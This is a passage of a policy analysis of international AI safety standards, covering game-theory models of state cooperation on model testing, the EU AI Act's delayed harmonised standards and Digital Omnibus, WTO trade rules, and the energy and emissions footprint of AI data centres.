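| **A uses B's test** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both states use the same test, neither gains by switching on its own, so either test can become a stable common standard. But they may fail to agree on one. If neither state knows whether the other will give way, the balanced strategy is for each to insist on its own test 60% of the time. They then match only 48% of the time and get an average payoff of 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either could have had by giving way at once.

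The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that international communications mostly posed this kind of problem. States disagreed over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of arrangements where nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. In the table, these points are the outcomes worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), and Krasner argued that relative power decides between them. States created shared rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, and changed those rules as power shifted. They created none for broadcasting and satellite observation, where power was uneven and governments disagreed about basic principles. A powerful state can therefore get its own standard adopted, but it may also be able to do without a common one.

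### Paying for safety when others may not

Now suppose that A and B must each decide whether to require costly testing of frontier models. If both do, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 4, because companies in the state without the requirement release their models sooner.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 1 more by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. If the states instead face the same choice every year, and each would answer a refusal by refusing from then on, testing is the better choice for any government that values a payoff next year at more than a third of the same payoff this year.

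These payoffs leave out harm that crosses borders. Let x be a loss that both states suffer when either one fails to test. The loss may occur once, even if both fail to test, or once for each state that fails. The table gives one state's payoff in each case.

| What the states do | No shared loss | One loss of x if anyone refuses | A loss of x for each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3 | 3 | 3 |
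| This state tests alone | 0 | −x | −x |
| This state alone refuses | 4 | 4 − x | 4 − x |
| Neither tests | 1 | 1 − x | 1 − 2x |

With the single loss and x set at 2, a state that expects the other to test gets 3 by testing and only 2 by refusing, so joint testing is stable. It is stable for any x above 1. But if the state expects the other to refuse, it gets −2 by testing and −1 by refusing, so joint refusal is stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. How much trust it takes depends on x. A state does better by testing if the chance that the other will test is greater than 1/x, which means more than 50% when x is 2 and more than 25% when x is 4.

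If each refusal brings its own loss and x is above 1, a state does better by testing whatever the other state does, so trust no longer matters. With x at 2, for example, a state facing a refuser gets −2 by testing and −3 by refusing.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) helps to explain the difference. It is about companies rather than states, and it lists five conditions that favour cooperation: high trust, large gains when everyone cooperates, little to lose by cooperating alone, little to gain by defecting alone, and heavy losses when everyone defects. When a single disaster would harm everyone, the last two conditions improve but the third worsens, because whoever tests alone pays for the test and still suffers the disaster.

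The threshold of 1 depends on the payoffs chosen here, because joint testing is stable only if x exceeds the extra gain from refusing alone. If a military lead raised the lone refuser's payoff from 4 to 10, x would have to exceed 7.

Most real standards pose both problems in turn. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to describing an issue as a single game, since governments usually have to bargain over terms before they can worry about enforcing them. He also found that a long future makes cheating less attractive but makes the terms more worth fighting over. Suppose a standard will last ten years and yields the coordination game's payoffs every year. A state that gives way immediately gets 20 in total. If it holds out for a year, it gets 27 if it wins and 18 if it then has to give way, so holding out is worthwhile if its chance of winning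 is above about 22%. If the standard lasts only three years, a state that holds out for a year and is certain to win gets no more than it would by giving way immediately. Governments may therefore argue longest over the standards they expect to last.

### Which AI risks fit which game

Some harms need only one careless developer. Once anyone can download a model that teaches people to make a dangerous pathogen, a second such model adds little to the danger. Loss of control over a superintelligent system could be similar. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats it as a danger to the winner of a race as much as to the loser. Economists call protection against such harms a "weaker-link" good. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) explains that adding to a smaller contribution to such a good has more effect than adding the same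 amount to a larger one.

Other harms, such as fraud and routine cyberattacks, increase with each country whose models readily help with them, because criminals everywhere gain another tool. Testing by one country is therefore useful even if its neighbour refuses to test.

The same danger can fit either version, depending on how likely it is. Suppose that each untested system independently has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. One refusal raises the risk from zero to 15%, and a second raises it to almost 28%. The second refusal adds nearly as much risk as the first, so restraint remains worthwhile after the other state has refused. If each system had a 90% chance of causing the same catastrophe, the second refusal would add only nine percentage points, so a government would have less reason to be careful on its own, even though disaster would be far more likely.

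Researchers have applied this reasoning mostly to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build it would be a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the race is so dangerous. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states that can either pause or race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. If their formulas are applied to two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything, a joint pause becomes stable once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Once that ratio reaches about 8.9, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between those two ratios, a state does better to pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too.

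They also find that when payoffs are unequal, a state far ahead may pause while the one behind races to catch up. Their model concerns a moratorium, which requires states to give up far more than a testing standard does, and the 15% is their assumption. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the basic result does not depend on their numbers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly concludes that adding cumulative risks such as misuse to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

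For many everyday uses of AI, x is close to zero. Biased hiring software mostly harms people in the country where employers use it, and that country can require tests for its own reasons. A shared test would still save developers from doing the work twice, so agreeing on one is a coordination problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios, makes similar distinctions. It classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game. These classifications are the paper's own, and nobody has measured what governments would actually gain or lose.

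### When large markets agree and when they don't

Two-state games leave out other countries. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, included them in his book *All Politics Is Global*, which he summarised in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007). In his theory, governments with large markets, which at the time were the United States and the EU, make the rules. The result depends on whether those powers agree and how other countries align. Milton Mueller, a critic of the book, set out these conditions in Cato Unbound's *Best of the Blogs* (2007).

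| Large powers | Other countries | Result | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly accept | Harmonised standards | Technical coordination of the internet |
| Agree | Resist | Club standards | Stricter financial codes after the crises of the 1990s |
| Disagree | Divide into camps | Rival standards | Genetically modified crops |
| Disagree | Want many different things | Sham standards, which nobody can enforce | Article 19, the international guarantee of free expression |

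In the financial case, the United States and the EU worked through a club, the Financial Stability Forum, because strict codes meant high costs for banks in developing countries and universal organisations expected consensus. Weaker countries can block a proposal in a universal body, but the large powers can then take it elsewhere. The United States and the EU split over genetically modified crops because their farmers, biotechnology companies and consumers had too much invested in their own rules. Drezner (2005) explains in *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* that such a split spreads because a standard becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it, so each power recruits allies.

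China's market is now large enough to make it a third power, which means the four categories can overlap. Two powers could share a standard that the third rejects, making it a club standard for its members and a rival one for everyone else. Governments might also reach different results within a single subject, such as harmonising the method for testing a model's hacking skills while keeping rival limits on the acceptable score.

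Florini, replying in Cato Unbound (2007), accused Drezner of badly overstating the power of states and neglecting companies, civil society and smaller countries. This objection has some force for AI, since companies draft most of the standards and control the models that need to be tested.

### Why some countries get more of what they want

Krasner and Drezner both trace influence to the power of states, while Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli trace it largely to how well a country's own standards system fits the international one. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) reports their 2001 and 2002 survey of standards managers in five manufacturing industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which received 1,385 responses. Most managers on both sides of the Atlantic expected standards to become more international, but 93% of the European companies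 thought standards should be developed "first and foremost" internationally, compared with 52% of the American ones.

Economic power doesn't explain the gap in satisfaction between European and American companies, because the two economies were equally strong. Büthe and Mattli explain it by institutional fit. A European country usually has one national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes news down to companies and combines their views into one position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies that treat information as something to sell to members. By the public enquiry stage, the last chance to change a draft, 83% of European companies typically knew about a relevant standard, compared with fewer than 70% of American ones. European companies were also more likely to take part often, even after Büthe and Mattli allowed for company size, exports and the cost of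 switching.

Asking the government for help was uncommon in both places. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli conclude that influence depends on having timely information and presenting a united position.

Büthe and Mattli's survey is now almost 25 years old and covers products such as steel and rubber. Americans start from a stronger position in AI, since they hold SC 42's chair and secretariat, and NIST's zero drafts give their experts a common text early. China's state-led system should be good at presenting one position, but the survey included no Chinese companies. Its findings are compatible with Krasner's if good organisation wins arguments inside a committee but power matters more when a government can safely ignore the committee.

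### Does disagreement prevent common standards?

The claim that divergent regulatory stances prevent common safety standards rests on four premises:

1. Governments have different regulatory stances.
2. Governments with different stances want different safety standards.
3. A government would rather have no common standard than accept one it did not want.
4. A common standard needs the agreement of every major government.

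The first premise is true, but the second is often false. Two governments can use the same test under very different laws, though agreeing on a test gets harder once a law depends on its details.

The third premise matters most, and whether it holds depends on how much a state loses by switching. In the coordination game, the state that gives way still gets 2 instead of 0. If switching lowered that payoff by more than 2, the state would keep its own test whatever the other state did, and the two would have no deal to make. Drezner expects such losses to be largest in mature or immobile industries whose members have invested heavily in existing rules. A new field such as AI agents should therefore be easier to standardize than AI in cars or medical devices, where regulators and manufacturers already have much to lose.

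The fourth premise is false for formal standards, which can be adopted despite a minority's objections, and for club standards. Companies may also apply a large market's rules in other countries without any agreement, as in the "Brussels effect". But the premise is nearly true for harms that a single careless developer can cause. If a country that builds frontier models refuses a standard, most of that danger remains even if every other country adopts it.

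The argument also leaves out a common reason cooperation fails. Two governments with identical laws and fears can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma, each waiting for the other to pay for testing, so making regulations more alike would not solve the problem.

### What the games leave out

Different parts of a government can have different payoffs. A trade ministry may care most about releasing models early while a security agency worries about their risks, and elections can change which of them prevails. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their model, noting that a president facing an election may put short-term gains first. They also cite Biden's 2023 executive order as a sign that governments were taking loss of control more seriously. Trump revoked that order in 2025, which suggests that such concern can quickly stop guiding policy.

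Governments also act on the loss they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise, so rivals can reach different conclusions about the same systems. Suppose A believes that x is 3 and B believes it is 0.5. B will refuse whatever A does. If the loss occurs only once, A will then refuse too, despite its fears, because testing alone would bring −3 and refusing −2. If losses add up, A will test alone. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes such beliefs in its model. A shared way to measure the risk could narrow the gap between the two estimates, which is a reason to agree on measurement before arguing about limits.

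Finally, a government may be unable to see whether others comply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that countries could sign safety agreements and continue in secret through classified programmes or private companies. Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, it may also lead honest governments to refuse because they doubt each other. The problem grows with the number of countries. If a government is 90% sure of one partner, a single shared loss has to exceed only 1.1 for testing to be worthwhile. If it needs nine partners and is independently 90% sure of each, the chance that all of them will test is 39%, and the loss has to exceed 2.6. Published test results could raise that confidence without changing anyone's payoffs, but governments that classify their tests cannot offer the same reassurance.

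## Laws that depend on standards: the European Union's experience

The harmonised standards meant to support the EU's AI Act did not exist when the Act came into force in August 2024. In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's main duties, partly because most of those standards were still missing. European bodies are writing many of them separately from international standards, although the subjects overlap.

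### From legal duties to technical standards

The standards cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for these systems in areas such as risk management, data and human oversight. Article 17 requires the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to run a quality management system. The requirements are worded generally. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so engineers need a standard that specifies how to choose and measure that level. A code of practice covers general-purpose models instead.

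The European Commission first asked for standards on 22 May 2023, in request M/593, which it replaced in June 2025 with a second request, M/613. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Energy use is not among them, though the general aims include environmental protection.

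A standard passes through these steps:

1. *Request.* The Commission sends its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They may refuse it.
2. *Drafting.* Experts in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, write the text. An annex must match its clauses to the articles of the Act.
3. *Assessment.* The Commission checks whether the draft could support the law.
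4. *Enquiry.* National bodies consult the public and vote.
5. *Formal vote.* National bodies vote on the final text, though CEN and CENELEC can skip this step if the enquiry went well.
6. *Citation.* The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A system that follows the standard gains Article 40's presumption of compliance only after the last step. A regulator can still show that the system does not comply, and a provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way. For some biometric systems, however, following the standards lets the provider do its own assessment instead of paying an outside body.

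Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, which give the same presumption, if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused a request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. Second, there must be no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable time. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline, but the second condition will be harder to meet while their drafts are progressing.

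The Commission's role in drafting has grown. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) described CEN and CENELEC as private bodies whose work it did not interfere with, and said it could review standards only once they were drafted. By November, it planned to assess every requested draft before the enquiry, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with JTC 21. The Commission had already found so many problems in the cybersecurity draft that the drafting team was rewriting it.

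### One company, two management standards

The Commission's request allows European standards to use ISO or IEC texts in full or in part, but only if these are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI published in December 2023, does not cover all the Act's quality management requirements, as ETUC noted. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard for Article 17, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 while in draft).

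| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What it manages | An organisation's AI activities, whether it develops, supplies or uses AI | A provider's work on the AI systems it puts on the market, including after sale |
| Whose risk counts | Mainly the organisation's, though it must also assess effects on people and society | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system may harm |
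| What "risk" means | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Who decides what is acceptable | The organisation, using its own criteria | The provider, within limits set by the Act |
| Legal effect in the EU | None by itself | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

The definition of risk in the right-hand column is the Act's own, which the request obliged JTC 21 to respect.

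Suppose a Canadian company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells software that ranks job applicants. Its tests show that the software wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants over 55 and 2% of younger ones. Under the standard, the company has to assess this effect and decide what to do about it. It might record its conclusion that the gap is within its own limits because customers still fill their vacancies. An auditor who found that the company had followed its procedures could renew the certificate.

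In the EU the same gap is a risk to older applicants, even if the company never loses a customer over it. The Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible. The company also needs a written strategy for complying with the Act, a plan for monitoring the software after sale, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. It can reuse much of what it built for the first certificate, such as staff training, internal audits and document control, but the certificate does not show that it has met the Act's other requirements.

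Full compliance with EN 18286 gives the company a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. It must separately show that the software meets Articles 9 to 15, because a well-run company can still sell a biased product.

An international standard can sometimes support binding law. Medical device makers use ISO 13485, an international quality management standard that the Commission has cited in support of EU law. It was written for regulatory purposes from the start, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 was meant for any organisation in any country. SC 42 could in principle write a regulatory standard for AI too, but delegations from countries with no comparable law would have little reason to spend years on it.

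### How European and international bodies share texts

The Vienna Agreement of 1991 between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 between the IEC and CENELEC, are meant to prevent duplicate work. A European body can adopt a finished international standard, or the two sides can develop a text together, with one leading and both voting at the same time. When this works, companies everywhere can use the same document.

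JTC 21 still uses both methods. From November 2025 to February 2026, CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, alongside EN 18286. ETUC listed several joint projects led by the international side, including standards on logging, statistical tests of neural networks and evaluating language software. The European side kept risk management, datasets, bias, cybersecurity and most of the work on trustworthiness. The international committee generally leads on how to record or measure something and JTC 21 on what the law requires, though there are exceptions, such as a European project on computer vision.

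Cooperation seems to have become harder. Logging was supposed to be covered by an international project, ISO/IEC 24970, and by a European draft, prEN 18229-1, that also dealt with transparency and human oversight. By July 2026 the draft's title mentioned only logging, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). A separate European text on logging suggests that JTC 21 did not think the international one was enough for the Act, although companies may be able to use the two together.

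Copyright is another source of strain. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission warned in its request for AI standards that they may be subject to requests for access. ISO and its members earn money by selling standards, and free access to a European standard also gives free access to any ISO text it contains. ISO and the IEC sued the Commission later in 2024 over the release of standards that include their material. The dispute gives them a reason to be wary of letting EU law use their texts, whatever they think of the law's content.

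This evidence suggests that cooperation has narrowed but not ended. The two sides are writing for different users, and the Commission can refuse to cite a text that the international committee considers finished. The evidence does not show that the two sides disagree about the dangers of AI.

### How the standards fell behind

The original request, M/593, gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025. Their experts started from a proposed law that the Parliament and member states were still changing, and in September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. M/613 aligned the request with the final Act and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, but the Commission adopted M/613 only ten weeks before that date, and the organisations missed the new deadline too.

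In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. According to the organisations' *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standards without a formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. They hoped to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

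CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) describes objections from several committee members, who thought that a smaller group and fewer stages would weaken consensus and could seriously harm standardisation. The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which agreement was hardest. Leaving comments for later also creates a practical problem, because a company might build its procedures around a first edition that JTC 21 already intended to revise. CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry would stay open to everyone and that the measures were temporary.

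Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained more broadly that the Commission was not doing enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman still called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

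#### The Digital Omnibus

By then the EU had changed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments that would tie the rules for high-risk systems to the availability of standards or other support. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the rules would apply to uses such as hiring six months after the Commission confirmed that the support was ready, and to AI in regulated products after 12 months. Without that confirmation, they would still apply to the first group on 2 December 2027 and to the second on 2 August 2028.

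This would have given the drafting committee some control over when the law took effect. If the Commission had confirmed the standards at the end of 2026, the hiring rules would have applied from about the end of June 2027. Every further month of drafting would have postponed them by a month, up to the final date. A company that disliked the rules and had engineers in JTC 21 would have had a reason to work slowly.

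Industry groups disagreed about whether to link the delay to standards. SME United, which represents small businesses, supported the link, and the telecommunications industry wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates. Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay or the wider reopening of the Act.

The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, keeping the two latest in the Commission's proposal. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July, six days before the first rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

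| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The delay will affect some systems for longer than 16 months. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not change the design significantly. The delay therefore lets more systems qualify for this exemption.

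### Where the standards stand now

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation took effect nearly three years and five months after the first request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that providers who follow the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17.

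The other main standards were further behind. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes what each one covers and how far it had progressed by early 2026. The table combines this with later evidence where it exists.

| Standard | Subject | Latest public sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Working draft in early 2026 |
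| prEN 18229-1 | Logging; originally also transparency and human oversight | Draft issued nationally on 1 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft in early 2026; enquiry planned for February |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft issued nationally on 1 July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Working draft in early 2026 |

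The July dates come from Slovenian copies of the two drafts, the second of which appears in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). JTC 21 had planned to start the enquiry on prEN 18229-1 on 23 January, so if the Slovenian copy marks the start, that draft was about five months late. Some of the working drafts may have advanced since the spring, but EN 18286 appears to be the only standard the Commission has cited. With less than a month of 2026 left, CEN and CENELEC are very unlikely to deliver the whole set this year.

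JTC 21's confidentiality rules make its progress hard to follow, because people outside the committee generally cannot read a draft until it reaches enquiry. Japan and Canada sent observers to the committee's November 2025 meeting, but a foreign government without observers may first see a requirement when the text is nearly finished.

Delay also makes a standard's content more dated. Nannini and colleagues point out that detailed surveys of attacks on AI agents appeared after the drafting cycle for the cybersecurity standard, and its working text did not yet reflect them. The committee can add such findings later, but each addition takes time and may reopen an argument.

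### What caused the delay?

The United States has pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules. In August 2025, for instance, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he said discriminated against American technology companies. The Commission proposed its delay three months later. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) cites both "considerable geopolitical pressure" and the missing standards as background to the proposal.

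Foreign pressure is a poor explanation for the delay in the standards themselves, because CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, four months before Trump returned to office. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who co-wrote *AI Agents Under EU Law*, attributes the delays to the number and complexity of the standards, limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for consensus in a large, diverse committee. The Commission had also asked for standards on matters that had no established good practice.

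Similar delays have occurred in fields where no foreign government was pushing for them. Smith cites a European cement standard whose revision had taken more than a decade. Makers of internet-connected radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessment.

The effects of a shortage of experts are harder to separate from those of the consensus rules. Commission officials mainly blamed the shortage, which is convenient for the Commission because it draws attention away from its decision to request standards before the law was finished. But JTC 21 itself was appealing for more contributions to its dataset standard in late 2025. At the same time, its risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and a few more engineers would not have settled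 all of them. The October measures cut the number of people and votes involved, which suggests that CEN and CENELEC also saw reaching agreement as a large part of the problem.

A standards committee that deals with fundamental rights needs lawyers, consumer groups and trade unions as well as engineers. Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 meeting. Wide participation gives the standards more legitimacy, but each new participant can raise objections that the few experienced drafters then have to answer.

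Foreign pressure probably mattered more to the decision to postpone the law. The EU could have kept its dates and either relied on common specifications or let companies prove compliance without standards. American complaints made both options less attractive. But European businesses also wanted a delay, and many member states had not set up the authorities needed to enforce the rules. The length of the delay also fits the technical explanation. If the standards had arrived at the end of 2026 as planned, companies would have had about 11 months to apply them before the first new date. If the EU postpones the rules again after most of the standards are in place, the case that political pressure was the main cause will be much stronger.

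### Trade rules and foreign objections

A country that thinks the EU should have used ISO/IEC 42001 can appeal to trade law. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for "technical regulations", meaning mandatory rules about products, where such standards exist or are about to be completed. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues a legitimate aim and follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Under a separate code in the agreement, standards bodies should also use international standards for their voluntary texts.

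The main exception allows a government to depart from an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Legitimate aims include protecting health and safety and preventing deception. The agreement does not name fundamental rights, but its list of aims is not exhaustive, so the EU could argue that they count.

The EU has lost such a case before. Its rules let traders sell only one European species of fish as "sardines", while an international food standard let them sell other species as sardines if the name also identified the fish's origin or type. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in its favour. The Appellate Body also held that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate.

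A complaint about ISO/IEC 42001 would be harder to win. The standard largely lets organisations set their own risk criteria, and the complainant would have to show that it could still protect job applicants as well as the Act's requirements do. The EU could answer that ISO/IEC 42001 has no procedure for reporting incidents to European authorities. A complaint about a measurement standard might be easier to win. If JTC 21 wrote its own method for testing language software when an international method gave the same information, the EU would struggle to explain why the international method was inappropriate.

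The agreement does not cover services, so it applies more clearly to the AI in a medical device than to a hiring tool that runs on a distant server. Enforcement is also weak. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. As a result, a losing government can often stall a case by appealing. The EU, China and some others have agreed on a substitute, but the United States has not joined it.

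The EU notified WTO members of the proposed Act in 2021, giving them a chance to comment, and no government is known to have started a formal dispute over it. The United States has mostly objected through direct political pressure, complaining that European regulation burdens American companies. The EU would remove little of that burden by adopting ISO/IEC 42001. An American provider of hiring software would have one fewer management standard to follow but would still have to meet Articles 9 to 15.

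## Whether climate and energy belong in AI safety standards

The European Commission's 2025 request for AI standards leaves out energy use, even though the AI Act calls for standards on it. Some other governments want the subject kept out of shared texts altogether. When officials argue about "climate" in AI policy, they may mean any of three things:

- AI's footprint, meaning the electricity, emissions, water and materials that AI systems use up;
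- climate as a topic, meaning what a chatbot tells people about global warming;
- energy supply, meaning whether a country can power enough data centres to lead in AI.

A government can be strict on one of these issues and lenient on another. China, for example, wants far more power for AI but limits how much of it data centres may waste.

### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. They used about 415 TWh in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the agency projects 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, which implies growth of about 16% a year, close to the 17% rise between 2024 and 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase, or nearly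 390 TWh.

AI's effect on the climate depends on how utilities generate the power it uses. *AI's Environmental Impact Drives New Guidelines for Data Centres* gives an upper estimate of 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from AI systems in 2025, about 0.2% of global emissions from fossil fuels. That share is still small, but the local effects can be serious where water is scarce or the grid is weak. JURIST's *UN calls for AI regulation amid expanding environmental footprint from daily use* reports a United Nations University study of June 2026, which predicted that by 2030 AI would use as much water as all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa need.

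The same study found that everyday use accounts for more than 80% of AI's energy demand, although public debate has focused on training. A standard that counts only the energy used to train a model would therefore miss most of the total. According to Envirotec's *UN report warns AI boom could intensify pressure on water* (2026), the study also covers carbon, water and land.

UN officials have asked companies to act on these figures. In 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres called on large technology companies to run all their data centres on renewable power by 2030. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, he said that data centres must switch to clean power and not "shift costs to vulnerable communities", according to The Siasat Daily's *AI could be climate savior or climate threat, says UNEP*. In June the UN also pressed AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land use, as The Next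 Web's *UN urges AI firms to come clean on their environmental costs* (2026) reports. These appeals are not binding. The 2030 target is also far above the IEA's projection that renewables will supply only about half of the *additional* electricity that data centres need by then.

### What governments want from data centres

| | Main aim | Rules on data-centre energy |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Build data centres and power plants quickly | Faster permits; no general efficiency or emissions limit for data centres |
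| European Union | At least triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years while keeping climate targets | Larger data centres must report their energy and water use |
| China | Move computing to regions with plentiful power | Mandatory efficiency limits, plus renewable power targets for new sites in national hubs |
| Gulf states | Attract AI companies with cheap power and land | State-backed companies and utilities plan supply around large projects |

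The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to reject "radical climate dogma" and build more generating capacity. On the day of its release, Trump revoked an order from Biden's last week in office that had offered federal land to data-centre developers if they brought new clean power. The administration worries mainly about a shortage of electricity, which it sees as a threat to the country's lead over China.

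China has the same ambition but regulates more of the footprint. It measures efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A July 2024 government plan aimed to bring the national average below 1.5 by the end of 2025, which means cooling and other overheads would use less than half as much energy as computing. The plan also aimed to have new data centres in the national hubs get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. These policies also save scarce power, so they are not evidence that Beijing puts the climate ahead of AI.

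In the EU, data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts of power must report their energy performance. The Gulf states compete in the AI industry mainly by supplying energy. Abu Dhabi is building a five-gigawatt AI campus with American partners and plans to run it on nuclear, solar and gas power, while Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain plans several gigawatts of capacity. A standard that treats energy use as a harm could make these governments' offer less attractive.

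Elsewhere, local opposition has pushed governments to act. Global News reports that after protests against data centres in Canada and the United States, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies. The companies are to limit pollution and noise from new sites and work with communities worried about water and electricity. Kenya also wants data centres, but a Kenyan representative quoted in Nation's *Kenya scores big at UNEA-7* rejected an "old extractive model" in which poor countries provide cheap land and water while others keep the value.

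### Measuring a footprint

Standards for measuring AI's footprint already exist, though most began in other fields. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is an international standard, part of the ISO/IEC 30134 series on data centres. It measures how much energy a building wastes but not where that energy comes from, so a coal-powered site can have an excellent PUE. Some operators also lower their PUE by evaporating water to cool their machines, which worsens their score for water use.

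ISO/IEC 21031, published in 2024, covers the emissions of software. Its formula is:

(E × I + M) / R

E is the electricity used, I is the carbon emitted per unit of that electricity, M is a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is a unit of useful work, such as one answer. Suppose a chatbot uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours to give a million answers, on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and its share of hardware emissions is 200 kilograms. The total is 1,000 kilograms, or one gram per answer. If the company moves the same model and chips to a grid that emits 0.05 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, emissions fall to 0.3 grams per answer.

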